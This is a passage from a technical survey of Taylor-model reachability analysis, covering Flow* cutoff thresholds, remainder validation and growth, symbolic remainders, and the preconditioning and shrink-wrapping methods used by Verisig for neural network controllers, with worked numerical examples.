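Tools designed to give guarantees can still have implementation errors. Qian and Platzer wrote a proof checker in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, and used it to check 17 flowpipe computations from three reachability tools. It accepted all eight from Ariadne and rejected all four from Flow* and all five from JuliaReach. In eight of the nine rejected computations, the remainder check failed at the first time step. A rejection doesn't prove that an enclosure misses reachable states, but the rejections led Qian and Platzer to implementation problems, which they used to produce definitely wrong enclosures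 for other systems. They attribute such errors partly to intricate floating-point algorithms.

### Too low and too high

If the threshold is too low, sweeping removes almost no terms. An example file in Chen's thesis models how bacteria regulate sugar metabolism, with ε set to 10⁻²⁰ and 53-bit numbers. One of the model's two variables starts between 25 and 26, where neighbouring 53-bit numbers are 3.6·10⁻¹⁵ apart. A single rounding can cause an error about 350,000 times as large as the largest term this threshold removes. A low threshold does little harm in such a small model, because an order 4 polynomial in two variables and time has at most 35 terms.

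If the threshold is too high, many small removed terms can add up to a large remainder. A term's contribution depends on where the tool removes it. In the Picard check, integration over a time step of 0.005 reduces the contribution of a removed term of size 10⁻⁸ to 5·10⁻¹¹. But when the tool substitutes the current state into the flowpipe's polynomial, a removed term can add the full 10⁻⁸. If the tool removes 150 terms of that size at every substitution, they can add 6·10⁻⁴ to the remainder over 400 time steps, even before the plant and controller amplify any of it.

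A high threshold also discards weak dependencies that the controller could have used. In the toy loop, a small term shrinks by about half per control step if it stays in the polynomial, but grows by half per step in a plain interval remainder, for the same reason as in the order 1 run. After ten control steps, a term of size 10⁻⁸ shrinks to about 10⁻¹¹ in the polynomial but grows to about 5.8·10⁻⁷ in the remainder.

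### Variables of different scale

The effect of a fixed absolute threshold depends on the model's units. If a polynomial for position in metres contains a term of size 5·10⁻⁶, a threshold of ε = 10⁻⁸ keeps it. If the user rewrites the model in kilometres, the same term has size 5·10⁻⁹ and moves into the remainder, although the physical system is unchanged. Scaling the polynomial's variables to [-1, 1] doesn't prevent this, because it normalises the polynomial's inputs, not its value.

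A neural controller can introduce such a change of scale inside the loop. The spacecraft docking benchmark, for example, divides positions by 1,000 and doubles velocities before they reach the network. A position term of size 5·10⁻⁶ becomes 5·10⁻⁹, below a threshold of 10⁻⁸, while a velocity term of the same size becomes 10⁻⁵. The network's weights might make the position term important again, but a sweep may have removed it by then.

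Errors of the same size in different variables can also affect the plant differently. Chen analyses a model of blood sugar in which the glucose level G changes at a rate that includes -X·(G + 4.5), where X measures the effect of insulin. At the start, X is zero and G lies between 13 and 14. A small error in X is therefore multiplied by about 18 in the rate, while an error in G is multiplied by X, which is close to zero. Using a single threshold for both variables doesn't account for this difference.

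Chen describes a Flow* settings file that lets users choose a separate order and remainder estimate for each variable, but only one cutoff threshold for all of them. Chen acknowledges that moving every small term into the remainder could be "too conservative" in some cases, and suggests simplifying with respect to particular variables instead. Users can also reduce the problem by choosing units that give all state variables similar magnitudes. Ariadne lets users change the sweeping method itself by choosing among several "sweeper" classes, which balance accuracy and computing time differently.

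### Published settings

The thresholds in Chen's thesis range over thirteen orders of magnitude:

| System | Variables | Cutoff threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Bacterial sugar metabolism | 2 | 10⁻²⁰ |
| Jet engine, Brusselator, Van der Pol, Lorenz, Rössler | 2–3 | 10⁻¹² |
| Coupled Van der Pol, Lotka–Volterra | 4–5 | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Two biological models | 7 and 9 | 10⁻⁹ |
| Electrical circuit | 6 and 8 | 10⁻⁸ |
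| Electrical circuit | 10 and 12 | 10⁻⁷ |

The threshold generally rises with the number of variables, in line with the advice for Flow* 1.2, but a large system doesn't always need a high one. Chen kept ε at 10⁻¹² for a seven-variable model of two aircraft avoiding a collision, and Flow* finished in 6.9 seconds.

These settings also matter for neural controllers, because Verisig 2.0 uses Flow* for the plant and POLAR builds on Flow*. In a closed loop, each control step adds a pass through the network, which means many more multiplications and more chances to sweep small terms into the remainder. A threshold that worked well for a plant alone may therefore be too high for the loop.

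None of the runs in the table changes the threshold alone. The closest thing to a test is the electrical circuit, which Chen and colleagues analysed at several sizes with two kinds of input current: one that varies smoothly and one that switches between three phases. From six variables on, they kept the order at 4 and the remainder estimate at ±10⁻⁵:

| Variables | Threshold | Longest time step | Smooth input | Switching input |
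|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10⁻⁸ | 0.02 | 73 s | 243 s |
| 8 | 10⁻⁸ | 0.01 | 176 s | 851 s |
| 10 | 10⁻⁷ | 0.005 | 205 s | 904 s |
| 12 | 10⁻⁷ | 0.005 | 402 s | 1,933 s |

Going from six to eight variables multiplied the time by 2.4 for the smooth input and by 3.5 for the switching one. Going from ten to twelve roughly doubled it for both. But from eight to ten, where the threshold rose tenfold, the time grew by only 16% and 6%, even though the longest allowed time step was halved. With dense polynomials, each multiplication would have taken about four times as much work. The higher threshold is the most likely explanation for the small increase, although the time steps Flow* chose may have contributed.

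Chen's thesis lists the six-variable circuit with switching input twice, once with a threshold of 10⁻⁹ and a remainder estimate of ±10⁻⁶, and once with 10⁻⁸ and ±10⁻⁵. Both entries give a time of 243 seconds, which suggests a single run with inconsistent labels, so they probably can't be used to compare the two settings.

Chen and colleagues report only computing times for the circuit results, not accuracy. A tenfold higher threshold lets each swept term contribute up to ten times as much to the remainder, but readers cannot tell how much conservatism this caused without the widths of the final enclosures.

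## How remainders grow in Flow*, and how symbolic remainders slow them

Every term that Flow* cuts or sweeps goes into the remainder, along with rounding errors and the error of the Taylor expansion. Flow* can keep the remainder small within a single time step by refining it. Keeping it small from one step to the next is harder, because plain interval arithmetic can make the remainder grow exponentially even when the plant damps every error.

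### Validating a remainder

At the start of a time step, Flow* computes a polynomial r(z, t) that describes the motion from a local starting state z. It then guesses a remainder I and applies the Picard operator

P(g)(t) = z + ∫₀ᵗ f(g(s)) ds

to the whole Taylor model r + I. If the result lies inside r + I, the guess is valid.

Qian and Platzer work through dx/dt = x², with z between 1 and 1.25 and a time step of 1/8. The polynomial is r = z + z²t, and the guess for the unknown error e is ±0.125. Substituting r + e into x² gives r² + 2re + e². Since r stays below 1.5, 2re lies within ±0.375, and e² lies between 0 and 0.016. Integrating over the time step divides both ranges by eight. Integrating r² also produces z³t² and z⁴t³/3, which r doesn't contain, so these count as error. The operator returns [-0.047, 0.082], which lies inside the guess.

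Chen justifies this test with Schauder's fixed point theorem. A continuous map that sends a compact convex set into itself has a fixed point in that set, and a fixed point of the Picard operator solves the differential equation. Since the solution is unique, the enclosure contains it.

Qian and Platzer prove the same result with a more elementary argument by contradiction. Suppose the true trajectory first leaves the enclosure at some moment. Until then it was inside, so the bound from the Picard operator applies, and that bound places the trajectory strictly inside the enclosure at that moment. The proof requires a small gap between the returned interval and the guess, which conservative rounding normally provides.

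A guess can be too narrow. In the same example, ±0.01 fails because z³t² and z⁴t³/3 alone can sum to 0.032. Flow* then multiplies the guess by a scale factor and tries again. If it doubles the guess each time, ±0.02 and ±0.04 also fail, but ±0.08 passes because the returned interval reaches only 0.063.

Widening the guess works here because the operator returns only a fraction of it. This factor is roughly the time step times the rate at which f changes with the state, or 1/8 · 2 · 1.5 = 0.375. With a time step of 1/2, r reaches 2.03 and the factor at the upper end is also 2.03, so the returned interval extends beyond the guess however wide the guess is. The true solution exists over the full time step, growing from 1.25 to 3.33 at most, but the test can't confirm it. A higher order wouldn't help, because the factor depends on the range of the states, not on the terms left out. Chen's algorithm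 stops once the guess exceeds a set width, and the user has to try a shorter time step or a smaller initial set.

### Refining it

Once a remainder is valid, each further Picard pass gives another valid remainder, usually narrower. In the example with a time step of 1/8, a second pass narrows [-0.047, 0.082] to about [-0.018, 0.064], and a third gives about [-0.007, 0.057]. The upper end can't fall below about 0.052, because the two missing terms reappear in every pass. Flow* stops refining when a pass doesn't narrow the remainder much.

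Chen and colleagues identify remainder evaluation as the slowest step of the standard algorithm. Flow* speeds it up by storing the polynomials' ranges in a queue during the first pass and reading them back in the same order later.

Chen demonstrates this on dx/dt = sin x, with initial states in [-1, 1], order 3 and a time step of 0.02. The tool approximates sin x by x(1 - x²/6), and the first pass stores seven intervals. One of them is [-1.02, 1.02], the range of x₀ + x₀t. Another is [0, 0.0404], which bounds the terms above the degree limit when the tool squares x₀ + x₀t. In the second pass, the remainder of that square is simply

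2 · [-1.02, 1.02] · [-0.0081, 0.0081] + [0, 0.0001] + [0, 0.0404] ≈ [-0.016, 0.057],

with no polynomial arithmetic at all. The first pass reduces the remainder of the solution from ±0.1 to ±0.0079, and the second to ±0.0046.

On the jet engine model at order 11, stored intervals cut the time on Chen's 2015 computer from 313 to 47 seconds, saving about 2.7 seconds for each of the 100 time steps. At order 8, they cut the time from 65.7 to 19.4 seconds.

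### Errors in the test itself

The guarantee depends on the tool carrying out the containment test correctly. Qian and Platzer found a small case where one version of Flow* returns a wrong enclosure. The equation is again dx/dt = x², with initial states between 0.875 and 1.125, order 2 and a single time step of 1/1024. The true solution starting from 1.125 exceeds Flow*'s upper bound by 1.3·10⁻⁷ before the step ends. They then gave Flow* a safety limit that the solution exceeds by 4.7·10⁻⁸, and Flow* still reported the system safe. On the same equation with different settings, the solver behind JuliaReach missed the exact answer by 1.8·10⁻⁶.

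These errors are tiny compared with the safety margins in most benchmarks, but large compared with the remainder of one time step, which was below 10⁻⁸ in Ariadne's first step on the Van der Pol oscillator. An independent check takes extra time but is feasible for long runs. Qian and Platzer's Lean checker verified all 372 steps of Ariadne's Van der Pol run in 16 seconds, and a run of 134,888 steps on the Robertson system, a model of a chemical reaction, in about half an hour.

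### From one time step to the next

Refinement reduces only the error that arises within the current time step. The remainder from earlier steps enters when Flow* substitutes the Taylor model of the current states into r. The new remainder therefore consists of the refined local remainder, the terms Flow* cuts during the substitution, and the old remainder as transformed by r.

The total can shrink. In one of Chen's examples, the polynomial at the end of the step is 1 + 0.08x - 0.04x² with a local remainder of ±0.1, and the current state is (0.1 - x₀², [-0.5, 0.5]). The substitution gives

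(1.0076 - 0.072x₀², [-0.25, 0.25]).

The remainder is half as wide as before because the coefficients are small. The old ±0.5 contributes only ±0.04 through the linear term.

With several variables, the signs of the coefficients matter too. Suppose the linear part of the step is a matrix A, and the old remainder is a box with half-widths w. Interval arithmetic encloses the image of this box in a box with half-widths |A|·w, where |A| contains the absolute values of A's entries. If A has entries of both signs, errors that would cancel over several steps add up instead.

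The Van der Pol oscillator shows the effect. From the polynomial that Ariadne computed for the first 0.02 units of time, one can work out what the step does to a small error (a, b) in the two state variables:

a → 0.998a + 0.020b
b → -0.153a + 0.978b.

If every time step applied this map, errors would shrink by about 1% per step in the long run. Replacing -0.153 with 0.153 would make them grow by about 4.4% per step instead. Over 50 steps (one unit of time), errors would be multiplied by roughly 8.7 instead of 0.6. The oscillator's actual matrix changes with the state, so these factors only indicate the scale of the problem.

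### The wrapping effect

A rotating square illustrates the loss. Rotating the square [-1, 1] × [-1, 1] by 45 degrees puts its corners on the axes, √2 from the origin, so the smallest box with sides parallel to the axes has a half-width of √2. Rotating that box by another 45 degrees and boxing it again gives a half-width of 2. After eight rotations the square is back where it started, but the box is (√2)⁸ = 16 times as wide, with 256 times the area. If the tool multiplies the eight rotation matrices first, their product is the identity matrix, and applying it returns the original square.

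Smaller rotations make the problem worse, because there are more boxes per turn. If N equal steps make up one full turn, boxing at every step multiplies the width by (cos(2π/N) + sin(2π/N))ᴺ:

| Steps per turn | Rotation per step | Growth in width per turn |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 45° | 16 |
| 72 | 5° | about 319 |
| 360 | 1° | about 480 |

The limit is e^(2π), or about 535, so shortening the time step reduces the local error but not this growth.

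In a Taylor model, the polynomial rotates the initial set without boxing it, so boxing enlarges only the remainder. The remainder starts small, which delays the problem, but it grows exponentially. At 535-fold growth per turn, a remainder of 10⁻⁹ reaches 0.15 after three turns and 82 after four.

### Storing the matrices

The remedy is to do with remainders what worked for the square: multiply the linear maps together first and box only at the end. Chen and colleagues already did something similar in Flow* 1.2 for linear differential equations of the form dx/dt = Ax + u, where u is an unknown but bounded input. Over a time step of length δ, the state is multiplied by the matrix Φ = exp(Aδ), and the input adds some vector from a set B. The flowpipe for step i is then

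Fᵢ = Φⁱ⁻¹F₁ + B + ΦB + Φ²B + … + Φⁱ⁻²B,

where adding two sets means taking every sum of an element of one and an element of the other. To avoid boxing, they represent the error part of B by its support function, which gives the extent of a set in any chosen direction. In their 2015 tests, Flow* took 106 seconds on a filter circuit with 34 variables and 198 seconds on a helicopter model with 29. The standard Taylor model method took much longer on every test.

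A nonlinear plant has no single matrix Φ, since every time step has its own map and the map isn't linear. Chen and Sankaranarayanan (2016), in *Decomposed Reachability Analysis for Nonlinear Systems*, introduced a method to reduce the build-up of error in this case. It now goes by the name of symbolic remainders. The idea is to split the polynomial for step i, evaluated at the end of the step, into two parts:

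rᵢ(z) = Aᵢz + Nᵢ(z).

The matrix Aᵢ holds the linear coefficients, and Nᵢ holds the constant and all terms of degree two or more. If the current state is q + e, where q is a polynomial in the initial state and e is the error, the next state is

Aᵢq + Aᵢe + Nᵢ(q + e) + Iᵢ,

where Iᵢ is the refined local remainder. The tool does not evaluate Aᵢe as an interval. It computes everything else with ordinary Taylor model arithmetic, which gives a new polynomial and an interval Jᵢ. The error therefore follows the recurrence

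eᵢ = Aᵢeᵢ₋₁ + Jᵢ.

If the initial set has no remainder, this expands to

eᵢ = Jᵢ + AᵢJᵢ₋₁ + AᵢAᵢ₋₁Jᵢ₋₂ + … + Aᵢ⋯A₂J₁.

Wang and colleagues write out the same recurrence for the layers of a neural network. The tool needs two lists, one of matrix products and one of intervals:

| After time step | Stored matrices | Stored intervals | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | J₁ | J₁ |
| 2 | A₂ | J₁, J₂ | J₂ + A₂J₁ |
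| 3 | A₃A₂, A₃ | J₁, J₂, J₃ | J₃ + A₃J₂ + A₃A₂J₁ |

At each step, the tool multiplies every stored matrix on the left by the new Aᵢ, then adds Aᵢ to the list of matrices and Jᵢ to the list of intervals. To evaluate the remainder numerically, it multiplies each matrix by its interval and adds up the results.

The tool still needs such a box at every time step to bound Nᵢ(q + e) and check the next local remainder, but the box never replaces e in the linear term. The old error thus appears twice in the same formula, as a box inside Nᵢ and in symbolic form next to Aᵢ.

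Suppose each time step rotates the state by 45 degrees and adds a new error of ±0.01 to both coordinates. The next table compares the half-width of the remainder with and without stored matrices:

| Time steps | Boxing at every step | Symbolic remainder |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.024 | 0.024 |
| 4 | 0.072 | 0.048 |
| 8 | 0.36 | 0.097 |
| 16 | 6.2 | 0.19 |
| 24 | 99 | 0.29 |

The two methods give the same remainder for the first two steps, because no error has gone through more than one rotation. After that, boxing at every step doubles the old remainder every two steps, while the symbolic remainder grows only as fast as new errors are added. In this linear example, the symbolic remainder also gives the smallest possible box, because the errors of different steps are independent.

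### What stays unprotected

The nonlinear part Nᵢ still uses the boxed error. Suppose a one-variable plant's time step maps y to y + 0.1y², where y = q + e, q ranges over [-0.5, 0.5] and the old remainder e lies within ±0.001. The linear term passes e on in symbolic form. The square adds 0.1 · (2qe + e²), which the tool can only bound by about ±0.0001. This bound is a tenth of the old remainder, and it goes into Jᵢ as if it were a new error unrelated to the old one. If q ranges over [-0.05, 0.05], the fraction falls to about a hundredth. Symbolic remainders therefore work best when the dynamics are close to linear over the current set of states, and are less effective when the set is large.

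The choice of coordinates also affects the split. If q ranges over [9.5, 10.5] in the same example, the square contributes about ±0.0021, twice the old remainder. Writing y = 10 + w turns the map into 20 + 3w + 0.1w². The linear coefficient rises from 1 to 3 because it now includes most of the square's effect, and this reduces the unprotected part to ±0.0001 again. This is one reason to expand around the middle of the current set, as the preconditioned versions of the method do.

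Symbolic remainders also can't recover information that Flow* has already discarded. When Flow* cuts or sweeps a term, the interval that replaces it doesn't depend on the initial state. Storing matrices keeps that interval from growing unnecessarily afterwards, but the interval still can't cancel against the polynomial.

In a closed loop, the neural network can interrupt the chain of matrices. If the remainder of the network's output is a plain interval, the tool treats the error in the control value as unrelated to the error in the state. The two errors then add up, as in the toy loop at order 1, however precisely the tool tracks errors inside the plant. This happens even in POLAR-Express, which uses symbolic remainders across the network's layers, because Wang and colleagues' algorithm converts them into one interval at the output.

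### Longer lists and resets

The lists take little memory. After 1,000 time steps with six state variables, they hold about 36,000 matrix entries and 6,000 intervals, less than half a megabyte in double precision. Computing time is the greater concern, because each step has to update every stored matrix. The total number of matrix products therefore grows quadratically with the number of steps, while the work of the plain method grows linearly.

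For six variables, 1,000 steps require about 500,000 matrix products, or 108 million scalar multiplications. This averages to the work of 2.4 multiplications of dense order 4 polynomials per time step, far less than building and checking a flowpipe takes. Over 10,000 steps, the average rises to about 24 polynomial multiplications per time step. A run as long as the 134,888-step one on the Robertson system would need about nine billion matrix products, although the matrices there are only three by three.

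Flow* therefore limits the length of the lists. When they reach the limit, it empties both and continues with the current remainder as a single box. With a limit of 100, a run of 10,000 steps needs at most a million matrix products instead of 50 million.

Each reset brings back the wrapping effect once. For a plant that rotates by one degree per time step, the effect of the limit on an initial error over one full turn is as follows:

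| Reset after | Growth in width per turn |
|---|---|
| every step | about 480 |
| 45 steps | 16 |
| 120 steps | 2.5 |
| 360 steps | 1 |

Even fairly short lists remove most of the growth here. But the growth per turn is still a constant factor, so even a limit of 45 steps would eventually make the enclosure too wide to be useful. A user with a long horizon has to weigh the extra matrix products from a longer list against the reduction in that factor.

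### The 2016 tests and work since

Chen and Sankaranarayanan compared a prototype with existing tools on benchmarks with 7 to 30 dimensions. The prototype combined the new remainder method with decomposition, which splits a large system into smaller ones. Each smaller system treats the variables it leaves out as unknown inputs that may vary over time within fixed ranges, which the tool computes region by region during the analysis. Decomposition reduces the number of terms in each polynomial, but it discards some of the dependence between the parts. This introduces errors that make slow remainder growth more important. Chen and Sankaranarayanan report that the combination can handle much larger nonlinear systems from comparatively large initial sets.

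A more recent variant replaces the stored matrices with extra variables. Le, McCandless and colleagues (2026), in *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers*, analyse controllers that choose their commands by gradient descent, which improves a plan in small steps, instead of using a neural network. Before each improvement, the controller predicts the next few states of the plant, and errors build up in these predictions. When the remainder of a predicted state exceeds a threshold, the tool turns it into a new variable. A remainder [a, b], for example, can become

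(a + b)/2 + (b - a)/2 · z, with z in [-1, 1].

The error is now part of the polynomial, so it can cancel in nonlinear terms as well as linear ones, which isn't possible with stored matrices. This makes the polynomial larger, so to limit its size, the tool later bounds all terms that contain the temporary variables and moves them back into the remainder.

Le and colleagues tested the method on a quadcopter moving in a vertical plane and on a cartpole, a cart that balances a pole. Both runs covered up to five seconds, with ten control steps per second and five or eight rounds of gradient descent per step. They combined the temporary variables with shrink wrapping, which absorbs remainders into the polynomial. On the quadcopter, the enclosures stayed fairly tight even without the temporary variables. On the cartpole, whose controller plans further ahead, the bounds diverged without shrink wrapping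 or symbolic remainders once the cart reversed direction. With both techniques, computing the enclosures took 4,237 seconds for the quadcopter and 19,570 seconds, about five and a half hours, for the cartpole.

The initial sets in these tests were very small. For example, the cart's position varied by only 0.0001 metres, and its other variables started at exact values. The method uses temporary variables for the predictions inside the controller, which use simple fixed-step formulas, but not for the plant's differential equation. It builds on Verisig and Flow*, so the plant's remainders still come from a Picard test at each time step.

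TERA, also from 2026, follows Chen's flowpipe scheme for the plant but uses shrink wrapping to limit the wrapping effect over long horizons. Iraky and Sogokon ran it on the Laub–Loomis system, a biochemical model with seven variables, and it enclosed the solutions from a small initial set over 20 time units in 13 seconds. They describe the enclosure as tight but give no widths, so the result doesn't show how TERA's remainders compare with those of stored matrices.

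## Verisig: rotating the Taylor model and absorbing its remainder

Symbolic remainders limit how much errors grow in the plant, but in a closed loop the Taylor models also pass through the neural network at every control step, and their remainders can grow again there. The Verisig tools use Flow* for the plant and focus on the network.

### Neurons as differential equations

The first Verisig used Flow* to solve the sigmoids' differential equations along with the plant's, so it had no separate method for the network. In this encoding, each neuron needs two variables, g and x. The variable g reaches the sigmoid's value at the end of the artificial time, and x is the neuron's input, the weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs. The input stays constant during the artificial time, but it can take any value in a set, so Flow* must treat it as a state variable.

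A layer of N neurons therefore adds 2N variables, and the network also needs a clock and an output. At the end of each layer, the system jumps to a new mode, computes the next weighted sums and resets every g to 0.5. The next layer reuses the same variables, so the number of variables depends on the network's width, not its depth. Ivanov and colleagues found that the running time grew linearly with the number of layers.

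The Mountain Car network has two hidden layers of 16 neurons each, so the encoding adds 32 neuron variables to the car's position and velocity. The equation for each g involves only that neuron's own input, so the polynomials have far fewer than the 82,251 terms of a dense order 4 polynomial in 34 variables and time. Flow* could handle networks with a few hundred neurons per layer, but it had to build a polynomial and check a remainder for every neuron at every artificial time step, although only the value at time 1 matters. In 2018, the twelve successful Mountain Car proofs took between 465 and 1,424 seconds each, about three hours in total. A quadrotor benchmark, split into sixteen pieces, took seven and a half hours.

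### A Taylor model for each neuron

In *Verifying the Safety of Autonomous Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2021) dropped the artificial time and passed Taylor models directly through the neurons, as in the toy loop. They expanded each sigmoid around the middle of its input range and bounded the error with Taylor's theorem, using the range of the next derivative.

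This was about ten times as fast on most benchmarks. Most Mountain Car pieces now took about half a minute. Each piece of an adaptive cruise control benchmark, in which a car has to keep its distance from another car that brakes suddenly, took about 25 minutes instead of more than nine hours. Some pieces of a racing car benchmark took less than an hour instead of more than a day. The speedup was smaller for the quadrotor, because the plant accounts for a larger share of its computing time.

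The new version also produced smaller remainders, but it still couldn't handle large initial sets. Ivanov and colleagues split the initial set into 20 pieces for the cruise control benchmark and 40 for the racing car. Larger initial sets made the remainders grow but hardly changed the time spent on the network. In the cruise control benchmark, uncertainty about the following car's velocity widened the enclosures much more than uncertainty about the leading car's position.

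### How the input range enters the remainder

In the Verisig 2.0 paper, Ivanov and colleagues trace this growth through a single neuron with two inputs, (p₁, I₁) and (p₂, I₂). The weighted sum is

(pL, IL) = (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + b, w₁I₁ + w₂I₂).

They expand the sigmoid to second order around a point a, with an error interval Iσ, and substitute the weighted sum. Multiplying out gives the neuron's remainder:

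½σ''(a)·(2·Int(pL)·IL + IL²) + (σ'(a) - a·σ''(a))·IL + Iσ.

The published formula omits the factor ½. Ivanov and colleagues want to reduce the term with Int(pL) because it multiplies the old remainder by the range of the polynomial.

Suppose a = 1, pL ranges over [0, 2] and IL is ±0.01. Since σ'(1) is about 0.197 and σ''(1) about -0.091, the terms other than Iσ add up to ±0.0047. If the tool could only bound pL by [-1, 3], the sum would be ±0.0056.

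A loose range does more harm through Iσ. The sigmoid's third derivative never exceeds 1/8 in size, so over a range of half-width r, Taylor's theorem bounds the second-order error by r³/48. Doubling the width of the range from [0, 2] to [-1, 3] makes this part of the remainder eight times as large, increasing it from 0.021 to 0.167.

### Preconditioning

Verisig 2.0 first rotates the coordinates to try to get better bounds. The idea comes from the integration of differential equations. Bünger (2021), in *Preconditioning of Taylor models, implementation and test cases*, credits Makino and Berz with inventing it for Taylor models. In *Recent Advances in the Validated Integration of ODEs*, they write the solution as a composition of two Taylor models. The inner model gives local coordinates as a function of the initial state, and the outer model maps these coordinates to the current state. The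 next time step changes only the outer model, so a good choice of coordinates can keep the inner remainder small for a long time.

In a composition of two Taylor models, the outer model must be valid for every value the inner one can take. Neher and colleagues show how composition can fail otherwise, using models of exp(x) and cos(x). Their model of exp(x) is valid for inputs between -0.693 and 0.693, but cos(x) reaches 1. At x = 0 the composition gives [2.339, 2.662], which does not contain the true value e ≈ 2.718.

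Verisig 2.0 applies the idea to each layer of the network in five steps:

1. It computes the layer's weighted sums and writes the resulting vector of Taylor models as c + Mx + N(x), with remainder I. Here c holds the constants, M is the matrix of linear coefficients and N holds the higher-order terms.
2. It factors M into QR. The columns of Q are perpendicular and have length 1, so Q only rotates or reflects, and R is upper triangular.
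3. It introduces new coordinates s = Rx + QᵀN(x), with remainder QᵀI. The vector is now c + Qs.
4. It computes the sigmoid's Taylor model as a function of s, using only the outer part, which has no remainder.
5. It substitutes the expression for s and gets an ordinary Taylor model in x again, which goes to the next layer.

The published pseudocode gives the inner remainder as QᵀI in one line and as I in another, but only QᵀI fits the factorization.

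As a small example, take two neurons with the inputs

(0.3x₁ + 0.2x₂, [-0.01, 0.01]) and (0.4x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.05x₁², [-0.01, 0.01]),

where x₁ and x₂ range over [-1, 1]. The rows of Q are (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, -0.6), and the rows of R are (0.5, 0.2) and (0, 0.1). The new coordinates are

s₁ = 0.5x₁ + 0.2x₂ + 0.04x₁² and s₂ = 0.1x₂ - 0.03x₁²,

each with a remainder of ±0.014. The neurons' inputs become 0.6s₁ + 0.8s₂ and 0.8s₁ - 0.6s₂.

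Ivanov and colleagues choose the linear part for the rotation because it usually contributes most to the overestimation when the variables range over [-1, 1]. They argue that bounding a rotated box causes less wrapping than bounding a slanted set. But each neuron needs bounds only on its own input, and the ordinary bound is already exact for linear terms. In the example, the first input lies within ±0.51, but a tool that boxes s₁ and s₂ first gets ±0.544.

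Substituting s back also widens the remainders. The inner remainders of ±0.014 become ±0.0196 on each input, almost twice the original ±0.01, before the activation acts on them. Neher and colleagues report the same effect in an example where rotating a remainder and rotating it back widens it from 0.00013 to 0.00025. They do this only to check the result, because their integration keeps the two models separate from one time step to the next.

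Verisig 2.0 recombines them after every layer, so the rotation loses its main advantage in the original method, which is protecting a remainder over many steps. Ivanov and colleagues considered keeping the layers separate, but they expected the benefit to fall after the first layer, since the innermost model would hold most of the variation. Even in the original method, the advantage takes time to appear. After two time steps of Neher and colleagues' example, the preconditioned remainders are 2.7 and 1.3 times as wide as those of the plain method.

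### Classical shrink wrapping

Shrink wrapping replaces a Taylor model with a slightly larger one that has little or no remainder, which can make later results tighter. Bünger (2017), in *Shrink wrapping for Taylor models revisited*, explains the benefit by squaring a quantity enclosed by (x, [-δ, δ]), with x in [-1, 1]. Ordinary Taylor model multiplication gives x² with a remainder of ±δ(2 + δ), so the enclosure runs from -δ(2 + δ) to (1 + δ)². Shrink wrapping first replaces the model with (1 + δ)x, which covers the same range. Its square is (1 + δ)²x², which can't be negative. For δ = 0.1, the enclosure improves from [-0.21, 1.21] to [0, 1.21].

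The classical method by Makino and Berz works on all state variables together. It removes the constants and multiplies by the inverse of the linear part, which leaves a polynomial of the form x + S(x), where S is small. It then finds a bound s on the size of S, a bound t on its partial derivatives and a bound d on the transformed remainder. With v variables, the shrink wrap factor is

q = 1 + d / ((1 - (v - 1)t)·(1 - s)).

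Multiplying the nonconstant part of the original polynomial by q is supposed to make it large enough to cover the remainder. When Makino and Berz computed the orbit of an asteroid, d was typically 10⁻⁷ and both s and t were 10⁻⁴, so each multiplication enlarged the set by only about one part in ten million.

Bünger found that the theorem behind this method is wrong. In one counterexample, the polynomial part is (x₁, x₂ + 0.24x₁² - 0.99) and d is 0.0052. The formula gives q = 2, but the point (1, 0.25) belongs to the original set and not to the doubled one. Scaling a curved set moves its boundary away from the origin, but not necessarily outward in every direction. A second counterexample shows that the theorem fails even when s, t and d are arbitrarily small. Tools that used it, including COSY's integrator, may therefore have produced enclosures without a valid guarantee.

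Bünger's correction stretches the polynomial's inputs instead of its output, so p(x) becomes p(qx), and each variable can have its own factor. The difference shows in an example from Neher and colleagues:

(2 + 4a + a²/2, [-0.2, 0.2]) and (1 + 3b + ab, [-0.1, 0.1]),

with a and b in [-1, 1]. The classical factor is 1.1125, and it widens the range of the first component from [-1.7, 6.7] to about [-1.89, 7.01]. Bünger's method needs factors of about 1.07 for a and 1.09 for b, and gives roughly [-1.70, 6.84].

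Both versions need the inverse of the linear part, which causes trouble when the plant squeezes the set much more in one direction than in another. Neher and colleagues compared three Taylor model methods on linear systems with three variables, starting from an initial set 0.002 wide in each variable. These are the enclosures of the first variable at time 100:

| System | No treatment | Shrink wrapping | QR preconditioning |
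|---|---|---|---|
| Contraction | ±3.7·10²² | ±1.5·10¹¹¹ | [0.1456, 0.1473] |
| Rotation | ±7.9·10³⁶ | [1.492, 1.495] | [1.492, 1.495] |
| Both | ±9.2·10⁴³ | ±1.6·10¹⁰⁷ | [1.346, 1.349] |

In the contracting systems, the linear part becomes almost singular, and shrink wrapping performs far worse than doing nothing. If a factor exceeds 1.01, Bünger's solver can guard against this by switching to another method, such as enclosing the set in a parallelotope, the higher-dimensional version of a parallelogram.

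Preconditioning also helped on the asteroid problem, which is nonlinear. With shrink wrapping alone, COSY's integrator completed 2.75 years of the orbit but not 5.5. With QR preconditioning and a modified form of shrink wrapping, it completed 23 years.

### The box reset in Verisig 2.0

Verisig 2.0 uses a much simpler form of shrink wrapping. It computes an interval for each state variable and replaces the whole Taylor model with

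xᵢ = cᵢ + qᵢzᵢ, with zᵢ in [-1, 1],

where cᵢ is the middle of the interval and qᵢ its half-width. The new model is a box with one linear term per variable and no remainder apart from rounding. Ivanov and colleagues report that in their first experiments this was as precise as the classical method. It also avoids inverting a matrix.

Verisig resets the Taylor model when the remainder exceeds both 10⁻⁶ and 1% of the model's total range. Resetting too often would discard useful information, while waiting too long would reduce the computation to little more than interval arithmetic.

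In the toy loop with a single neuron, the order 1 model after the first control step was (x₀/2, [-0.023, 0.023]). The remainder is 8% of the total range, so Verisig 2.0 would replace the model with 0.273z. This makes the uncertainty part of the polynomial, where it can cancel against the control value. After the second control step, the enclosure is ±0.140 instead of ±0.163, close to the true range of ±0.138.

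The reset also shrinks the polynomials. With six state variables and order 4, each polynomial can have 210 terms before a reset, but only two afterwards. The next layers and time steps then add terms again. Because the trigger depends on the remainder, a low order or a high cutoff threshold can cause more frequent resets. Terms that the tool has moved into the remainder then return to the polynomial as part of a single linear term.

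However, a reset gives each state variable its own polynomial variable, which can raise the later term count. The quadrotor benchmark has six state variables, only two of which are uncertain at the start. An order 4 polynomial therefore has at most 15 terms in two variables before a reset, and at most 210 terms in six variables afterwards.

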